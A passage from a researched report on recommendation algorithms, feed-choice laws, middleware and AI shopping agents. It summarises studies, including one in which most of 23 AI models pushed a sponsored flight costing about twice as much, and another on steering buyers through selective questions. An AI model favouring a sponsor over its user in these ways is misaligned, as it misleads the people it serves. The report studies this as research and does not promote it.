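| 20 | 18.6 | No | 600 |
| 40 | 20.8 | Yes | 680 |
| 100 | 7.8 | No | 920 |

The campaign works with 29 to 55 participants. With fewer, the pattern is too weak. With more, so many fans of the popular novel seem to like the niche one that the algorithm can no longer tell the two tastes apart. Participants still get the popular novel because they rate it higher.

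Fedorova and colleagues measure an engagement-driven platform's payoff by the total of all ratings, which rises with every participant. With 40 participants, the platform gains 160 while the four readers gain 20 between them. The platform gains even more when all 100 take part and the campaign fails. A protest against the algorithm can therefore benefit the platform and give it little reason to fix the original problem. The model leaves out what participants give up, such as the time they spend on books they don't want.

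Fedorova and colleagues then trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books from Goodreads data and simulated a campaign for ten niche books and their authors. Recommendations for the targeted readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But the campaign included 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books, far more than a real one would be likely to recruit. The same method would work for bots or for a group promoting something nobody wants.

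### Settings that the platform provides

Instagram's "Your Algorithm" lets users adjust their recommendations by editing a list of topics that Instagram infers they like from their activity (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). Instagram began testing the tool on Reels in October 2025, extended it to the Explore page in April 2026, and announced it for the main feed in June.

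Starting from a list based on the user's activity is sensible, because people forget many of their interests when asked to name them. But you can't tell much about a post from its topic. Someone who asks for more football could get match reports or furious arguments about referees, and an algorithm that maximises engagement will still choose the arguments if they get more engagement.

There seem to be no public figures on how many people use Your Algorithm or how much it changes their feeds. The best available figure for a similar choice comes from Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, in which 24% of the active users were already using the chronological feed at the start. But choosing a feed takes less effort than editing a list of topics, so the share who use Your Algorithm may be smaller.

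*Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta and other companies say users claim to prefer feeds without an algorithm but always engage less when they get one. "Always" may be too strong, since the fall in engagement on X was too small to distinguish from chance. Lower engagement also doesn't show that giving users this choice has failed, because they may be spending less time on posts that make them want to keep scrolling.

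Instagram could easily run a fairer test by prompting a random half of users to try the tool, then asking both halves a month later how many of the posts in their feed they had wanted to see.

### Separate rankers on one network

Users could also keep their network and get their ranking from another company, an arrangement often called middleware. Bluesky is the main working example. It describes its system as an "open marketplace of feeds", according to ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. For example, a news organisation could offer a feed of verified reporting and a university one about research. Users can keep several feeds for different purposes.

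An outside ranker on Bluesky runs its own server, which reads the network's public stream of posts, likes and follows. When a user opens the feed, the server sends back an ordered list of posts, which Bluesky's app displays. Changing feeds doesn't affect the user's account or contacts. This access was enough for Brady and colleagues to run their experiment. But the public stream doesn't show how long people look at each post, so an outside ranker has less data about its users than a commercial platform does.

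Whoever runs the feed has to pay for the server. A university or newspaper might do so for its own purposes, but those can bias the ranking, since a newspaper has a reason to put its own articles first. Other operators could charge users or sell advertising. It isn't clear which of these funding sources could support a ranker for millions of people. There seem to be no public figures on how many Bluesky users have moved away from the feeds they started with.

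A ranker that sells advertising has as much incentive to seek users' time as a platform does, but users can leave it more easily. If a rival ranker on the same network offered a better feed, a user could switch to it without losing any contacts. The first ranker would have to improve or lose its audience, at least if users can tell which feed is better for them.

Middleware works less well if people switch between several feeds in one visit, because the rankers then compete for their time. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, this competition can make each feed more addictive. Middleware makes it much easier to leave a bad ranking, but how the ranker earns its money still matters.

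Large networks funded by advertising have little reason to voluntarily let users choose another ranking, because the networks would lose control over how long people stay and where ads appear.

### What the law requires

Governments have mostly regulated the choice of feed within a platform. The main measures differ in what they let users change:

| Measure | What users can do | Status in early December 2026 |
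|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Choose a ranking that doesn't use profiling, on the largest platforms | In force |
| Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act | Choose recommendations or followed accounts as the default feed | Passed, but not yet in effect |
| UK opt-in campaign | Get recommendations only if they ask for them | Proposed by campaigners |
| EU data portability right | Take a copy of their data to another service | In force |
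| EU messaging interoperability | Exchange messages between a large messaging service and a smaller one | In force, but doesn't cover social feeds |

The EU's rule, which has applied since 2023, concerns profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict what someone will like. It lets platforms decide what replaces profiling. The Rundown AI's *Australia wants users to choose whether their default feed is personalized* reports that TikTok said its European feeds without personalisation would show popular local and global videos. A list of the most popular videos can still be an engagement ranking, since it shows what held other people's attention. TikTok also described separate chronological feeds of followed accounts and friends.

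Choosing a different feed has little effect if the app later switches the user back. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch Facebook and Instagram users to the personalised feed after they had chosen one without profiling. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom had brought the case, and Meta said it would appeal.

*My feed, My Way*, the Australian government's September 2026 announcement by Albanese and Wells, said platforms would have to notify new and existing users and let them choose their default feed. Users would choose between personalised recommendations and posts from accounts they follow. Some coverage described this as a move to chronological defaults, but the announcement doesn't say how platforms must order the posts from followed accounts, as GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points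 out. Platforms could still show the angriest of those posts first.

Parliament passed the act on November 25, with a 12-month transition period. The feed choice also depends on detailed rules that will specify which services must offer it and how the controls work, and the government is still consulting on those rules. The maximum penalty for breaching the wider duty of care is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The law may not last, because the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, promised to repeal it if his party wins in 2028, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). Taylor called it a "blank check for political censorship". That objection applies better to the act's rules on harmful material than to the feed choice, which doesn't remove any posts.

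*Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that most experts would have preferred recommendations to be off unless users turn them on. The choice of default could make a large difference. For example, if 20% of users choose followed accounts, 25% choose recommendations and 55% close the notification without answering, followed accounts would be the default for 20% of users if silence means recommendations, and for 75% if silence means followed accounts. The group that campaigned for the opt-in version in Australia is now asking for it in the UK. Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026) reports that the UK government responded by pointing to its social media ban for under-16s, which doesn't affect adults' feeds.

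None of these feed rules lets a user bring in an outside ranker or read friends' posts from another network. Data portability helps people keep their history when they leave, but it doesn't give them their friends' new posts. Interoperability between social networks would do more, because people could leave a network and stay in touch with friends who still use it. The EU requires this kind of interoperability only for messaging.

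### Objections to giving users the choice

Privacy is a serious problem for middleware on networks where posts aren't public. To rank someone's Facebook feed, an outside company would need to read posts by friends who never agreed to share them with it. Its software could instead run on the user's phone or inside the platform's own systems and score posts without keeping copies. This would protect friends better, but it would give the platform or phone maker some power over a rival. Choosing between a platform's own feeds avoids sharing posts with an outside company, although, as GeekRadar notes, choosing a feed of followed accounts doesn't tell users what data the app still collects.

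Another worry is that people will choose feeds that show only views they agree with. Milli and colleagues' simulated feed gives this some support. But their version that favoured civil posts suggests that a ranker could avoid the problem with little loss to users, though users would still have to choose that ranker.

Low take-up is a harder objection to answer, because an option that few people use can make the ranking worse for everyone else. In the search diversion example with one platform, the platform stops at an *s* of 0.8 to avoid losing the most distant users. Suppose the most distant 10% switch to a feed on the same platform that never diverts them, and everyone else ignores the option. Because the users most likely to leave have switched feeds, the platform can now show the other 90% the advertisement first on every visit without losing any of them. Its profit rises from 1.40 to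 1.41, while the value of a visit for those 90% falls from 0.10 to 0.09. This is a good reason to consider the default as well as the choice.

New rules can also burden small platforms more than large ones. The EU avoids much of this by applying its rule only to the largest platforms. The Australian Government's September draft of the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) let the minister exempt services that pose little risk or have few Australian users. The government later reduced some of the minister's powers, according to The Queenslander's *Social media bill revamp snatches minister’s powers* (2026), so the exemptions in the final act may differ.

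A feed of followed accounts is cheap to build, so losing users may hurt a small platform more than the cost of compliance. People who have used Instagram for ten years follow enough accounts to fill such a feed, but someone who has just joined a new app follows nobody. TikTok would have found it harder to challenge Facebook and Instagram if recommendations had been off by default. Asking new users to choose, as Australia plans to do, should be less of an obstacle, because they can turn recommendations on before they see an empty feed.

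## What changes when a personal AI agent compares platforms for the user?

A user agent is software that compares platforms' offers and chooses on the user's behalf. Comparing lists takes people time, but an agent can send the same request to thirty shops in seconds, so agents could increase the share of users who compare. In the search diversion example with two platforms, diversion fell from 1 to 0.29 as that share rose from two-thirds to all.

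However, platforms can respond by writing their descriptions to persuade the agent. In *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) ask when a user with such an agent does better than one who stays on a single platform.

### When every platform exaggerates

In their model, every platform offers one item each time the user wants something. The item has a true value *r* between 0 and 1, which the user discovers only by consuming it. The platform can't change *r*, but it can embellish the description. If it exaggerates with intensity λ, the agent sees a claimed value of

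$$A = r + \lambda(1 - r)$$

An honest platform sets λ to 0. A platform that sets it to 1 claims the maximum value for everything.

The agent subtracts a correction ω from each platform's claim and picks the highest result, with some randomness (ν). The corrections start at zero. After the user consumes an item, the agent learns its true value and moves that platform's correction towards the exaggeration it has just found:

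$$\omega_{\text{new}} = \omega + \eta\,(A - r - \omega)$$

Here η, between 0 and 1, is the speed of learning. The other platforms' corrections stay the same, because the user hasn't tried their items.

Without the corrections, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims the maximum. The descriptions then contain no information and the agent chooses at random, so the user gets the average of all the platforms, which may well be worse than the one they used before. A platform that toned down its claims would only be chosen less often. The biases don't cancel as they can in the model by Collina and colleagues, because every platform wants the same thing, which is to be picked. (Zheng and colleagues don't show that platforms would necessarily end up in this equilibrium.)

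The corrections let the agent tell platforms apart even if they all keep claiming the maximum value of 1. If a platform's items turn out to be worth 0.3, the agent learns to subtract 0.7 from that platform's claims. This is a form of reputation that doesn't require the user to remember anything.

Zheng and colleagues prove that the user does at least as well as on the original platform, on average, once the number of interactions *T* reaches

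$$T \ge \frac{n\Psi}{G - \delta/(2\nu)}$$

Here *n* is the number of platforms, *G* is what the user would gain if every claim were accurate, and δ is the largest amount by which any platform's exaggeration varies. Ψ depends on η and ν, and is at most 1 if η is 1. Suppose there are ten platforms, *G* and ν are both 0.1, and each platform always exaggerates by the same amount. The guarantee then requires 100 interactions if η is 1, but about 1,340 if η is 0.2, the value used in most of the experiments.

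With these numbers, the guarantee disappears if δ reaches 0.02. A platform that always claims the maximum exaggerates by 1 − *r*, so the guarantee fails once its items differ in value by 0.02, as almost any shop's would. But users can gain without a guarantee. In one simulation, they were reliably better off after 128 rounds, although the formula required 1,465.

### How more choice can start with a loss

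Zheng and colleagues also give an example in which the user is worse off at first as platforms are added. The user's original platform always supplies items worth *c*, one new platform supplies items worth 1, and all the others supply items worth nothing. All of them claim the maximum, and η is 1.

Suppose *c* = 0.6 and an agent choosing among ten platforms always picks the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. All ten platforms start at 1. After one purchase, a worthless platform drops to 0 and the original platform drops to 0.6. The best platform stays at 1, but so does every platform the agent hasn't tried, so even after finding the best one, the agent keeps sampling the others until it has bought from all eight worthless ones.

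| Purchases so far | Average value with the agent | Average value on the original platform |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| 21 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 0.60 |

The user breaks even after about 21 purchases. With 20 platforms it would take 46, and with 40 it would take 96.

A well-designed agent could avoid some of this loss by reading reviews or learning from other users' purchases, but in the model each agent learns only from its own user. Pooling users' records would spread the loss among them, but it would also give platforms more reason to plant fake experiences in the records.

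### Two simulated markets

Zheng and colleagues simulated 128 users over 4,096 rounds, with up to 32 platforms. In the first market, which was artificial, platforms learned how much to exaggerate. Users whose agents didn't correct for this did worse on average than on their original platform. With corrections, users gained an average of 0.048 on the 0-to-1 scale by the end, but they were still behind after 64 rounds, and about a third lost overall.

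For the second market, the researchers divided 2,048 musical instruments from Amazon among 32 imaginary platforms. Corrections again helped, but users' mean utility was still lower than on the original platform. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.0160 to 0.0004, just includes zero.

In the second market, users would have lost slightly even if every platform had been honest, so exaggeration wasn't the main problem. With 16 platforms, the best item available was only 0.039 better on average than the original platform's, compared with 0.178 in the artificial market, and the randomness in the agent's choices lost users 0.046. A less random agent produced a slight average gain, but the interval still included zero.

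The researchers measured an item's value by how closely its description matched the user's request, but this measure correlated weakly or even negatively with people's ratings. When they used a model trained on ratings instead, the average gain over the original platform became positive. The Amazon test therefore doesn't settle whether shoppers would gain. Keeping corrections beat not keeping them under both measures, so that finding is more reliable.

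The number of rounds is a bigger practical problem. At one purchase a week, 4,096 rounds would take 79 years. Someone might play that many songs in a few months. But Sun (2026) argues in *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* that people will mostly delegate purchases and bookings, where only the outcome matters, and keep choosing their own entertainment. If so, agents will have the least feedback on the choices people most want to delegate.

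### More platforms, the same few places

In *The User Asks, Platforms Compete*, Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used language models to simulate a market. They took people's Amazon histories, hid the last product each person had bought and liked, and had a model write a request that the product would suit. Six platforms each proposed one item with an explanation, the user agent shortlisted three, and a simulated user bought one or none.

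When the user entered one platform at random, the hidden product was among the candidates in about a fifth of cases. When the agent asked all six platforms, the product was among them in nearly nine out of ten cases, and the user bought it more than four times as often. Much of this gain comes from the study's design, because the researchers gave each platform that stocked the product at least an 80% chance of proposing it, and simple arithmetic then gives 20% and 87%. Real shoppers also have some idea of where to look, so they wouldn't choose a platform at random.

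Increasing the number of platforms from 6 to 24 made the hidden product about 8 percentage points more likely to be a candidate, but the user bought it 13 points less often because many more items were competing for the three places on the shortlist. Lengthening the shortlist from one place to six raised purchases of the hidden product by only about 2 points.

Platforms also gained by exaggerating. The third of them that wrote confident, one-sided explanations, without inventing facts, took 73 to 78% of the first places. When the agent kept records of whether each platform's earlier claims had matched the user's experience, their share fell to between 36 and 41%, and purchases of the hidden product rose by about 6 points. The results pointed in the same direction in tests with four models. But a language model also wrote the users' feedback, and real buyers often leave none.

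### A correct shortlist and a worse purchase

When an agent gives the user a shortlist, the user still has to make the final comparison. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models shoppers who give too little weight to quality when two products differ proportionally more in price, and too little weight to price when they differ proportionally more in quality. In the model, an AI assistant knows each shopper's tastes exactly and shows the two products that suit that shopper best.

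In an invented example, products A, B and C are worth 100, 70 and 40 to a shopper who gives quality only 60% of its full weight when price stands out. Without the assistant, the platform shows A at a price of 50 and C at 18. The shopper counts A's extra quality as 36, which is more than its extra price of 32, so they buy A and gain 50.

The assistant also shows B, which an outside seller offers at 25, and the new competition lowers A's price to 45. A's extra quality now counts for only 18, less than its extra price of 20, so the shopper buys B and gains 45. Buying A would have given a gain of 55. The shopper ends up worse off even though the assistant ranked the products correctly and A became cheaper.

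The losses may be modest once sellers choose their prices. I solved the model for qualities of 2, 1.2 and 1, with the neglected attribute counting for 65%, and found that about 4% of consumers make a harmful switch. Each of them loses between 1% and 6% of their earlier gain. Consumers as a group still benefit, because prices fall.

An agent that picks the product itself avoids this mistake, but it can make products more expensive. Shoppers who focus too much on price force sellers to keep prices low, and an agent that gives quality full weight removes that pressure. If three products have qualities of 2, 1.8 and 1, and the platform used to show only the better two, Guo and colleagues' formulas imply that the prices of those two rise by 50% and 37% when the agent adds the third. Consumers lose overall in this example, but they gain if the added product is a close enough substitute for the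 ones they already had.

### What shopping agents choose

Real agents don't know users' tastes exactly, and the way a shop presents its products can sway their choices. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had AI models buy from a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows. The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. The newest models they tested were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are well behind today's best, so the effect sizes may be out of date.

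Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini all favoured the top row. Given two identical products in the same column, Claude was 3.4 times as likely to choose the upper one, GPT-4.1 2.8 times and Gemini 1.4 times. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, while Claude favoured the middle two. Telling an agent to ignore position made little difference. An update to Gemini reversed its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a seller could lose sales after a model update without changing anything.

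*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found little position bias in most of the language models it tested and more in humans. The experiment used a different task, but it suggests that an agent with some position bias could still be less biased than its user.

The agents in the mock shop also avoided products labelled "sponsored". This is good for users, but it gives a shop that relies on advertising revenue a reason to block agents or find less obvious ways to promote products. Sellers can adapt too. When Allouah and colleagues had another AI model rewrite a product's description, the product's market share rose by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average, from a typical share of 12.5%.

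In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much such wording is worth. They showed AI models two equally good products, added a sentence to one description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. In 113,472 trials with headphones and coffee machines, each of six sentences or framings led models to choose the product at least 95% of the time when prices were equal. Yet the price increase needed to cancel the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. At the top of that range, a seller could charge $121 instead of $100 and still win half the sales.

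Some of this influence may be reasonable. If 10,000 customers really did choose a product, that is useful information. But one of the most valuable changes was to write that 9 out of 10 buyers keep the product, while the rival's description expressed the same fact as 1 out of 10 returning it. The main model in this study was GPT-4o, which is older than the three newest models in the mock shop.

*Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) found that agents that search the web also favour some sources over others, even when the items meet the user's request equally well.

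### Who pays the agent?

So far this section has assumed that the agent serves the user. If its provider earns money from advertisers or sellers, the user has the same principal-agent problem with the agent's recommendation as with the platform's list. The user can check the agent's records to catch a platform that exaggerates, but those records won't show whether the agent left out a better offer.

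The agent's records also make it harder for the user to switch to another agent. Suppose the agent in the cold-start example has finished learning, so that every purchase is worth 1, and its provider then starts steering the user towards sellers who pay. A rival agent without records would average 0.83 over the next 50 purchases. The first provider could therefore let the average value of its choices fall to 0.83 before switching would benefit the user, assuming the user hadn't noticed which platform the good items came from. The provider would lose this protection if users could take their records with them.

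OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Adults on the free plan or the low-cost Go plan can see them, but subscribers to more expensive plans don't. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages. OpenAI matches ads to the user's current conversation, past chats and earlier reactions to ads. It labels them, separates them from the answer, and promises that they "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". By May it had announced plans to expand the test to eight more countries.

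If OpenAI keeps that promise, this is a much smaller problem than a biased recommendation. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's advertisements may appear below its responses, so users see the answer first. It also found no publicly documented system that auctions places inside the text of an answer. OpenAI said in March that the test had not affected its measures of users' trust. Those are the company's own measures from the first few weeks, so they can't show how OpenAI will behave when advertising brings in more of its revenue.

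The advertising has since grown more elaborate. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which let users who click on an advertisement talk to an agent that the advertiser sponsors. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement, in which a general assistant stays loyal to the buyer and brands use separate, clearly disclosed sales agents. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that by October, ChatGPT's advertising system was running auctions and using a language model to work out what users wanted over several turns of conversation.

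Google puts ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. Sood (2026) reports in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* that Google is extending them to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions, and that it promises to label them clearly. In November, two weeks after Google said it earns less from AI Mode, Rijo (2026) reported in *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* that one answer contained four sponsored placements.

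Ad labels help only if people can tell which results they cover. *Google AI Mode Testing Blending All Products With Sponsored Products* (Schwartz, 2026) describes an apparent test that mixed advertisements with unpaid results under a line reading "Sponsored" and "All products". Schwartz, who writes about search engines for a living, couldn't tell from the screenshots whether all the products were sponsored.

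Google is also preparing to bring ads to its Gemini app (Adegbola, 2026, *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app*). *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private* reported in February that Anthropic had decided to keep conversations with its assistant, Claude, free of ads. Users who object to ads therefore have an alternative, though an assistant without ads could still earn commissions on what people buy.

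### Would an agent favour a sponsor?

In tests, AI models often promote a sponsor when their operator asks them to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, even though their instructions only gently encouraged them to favor the sponsor. A company could give such instructions with little technical difficulty, though the experiment doesn't show that any company does.

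Users can partly defend themselves with a short prompt. In the follow-up experiments, the most effective one cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. As the paper's title suggests, asking for a table can be enough. But people have to suspect a problem before they try this, and Salvi and colleagues found in their book experiment that most don't.

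A table also wouldn't reveal every kind of steering. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses a simulated shopping agent to study how an assistant could favour a sponsor through the questions it asks. For example, if the sponsor's laptop is light but runs down quickly, the assistant could ask a buyer about weight and never mention battery life, and every statement in the final comparison could still be true.

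Outsiders have difficulty checking AI shopping recommendations for commercial bias because the answers vary so much. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia et al., 2026) collected 1,536 responses to real shopping questions and found that the recommended products often changed when a request was repeated. An auditor would need to repeat each request many times to separate bias from chance. ChatGPT expressed a personal preference in 79% of the responses that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for the AI summaries in Google's search results. If people trust a personal recommendation more than a list, a hidden bias in ChatGPT would do more harm than one in the other two.

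An independent agent might avoid these conflicts by charging its users, but it needs access to the platforms it compares, and Sun notes that existing platforms may be reluctant to grant it. They have less reason to shut out an agent they run themselves. Amazon's shopping service already covers more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants, according to Guo and colleagues, and can buy some of them for the user. This gives shoppers more choice, but if Amazon earns more from sales on its own site, it has the same reason to favour its own listings in this service as in its search results.
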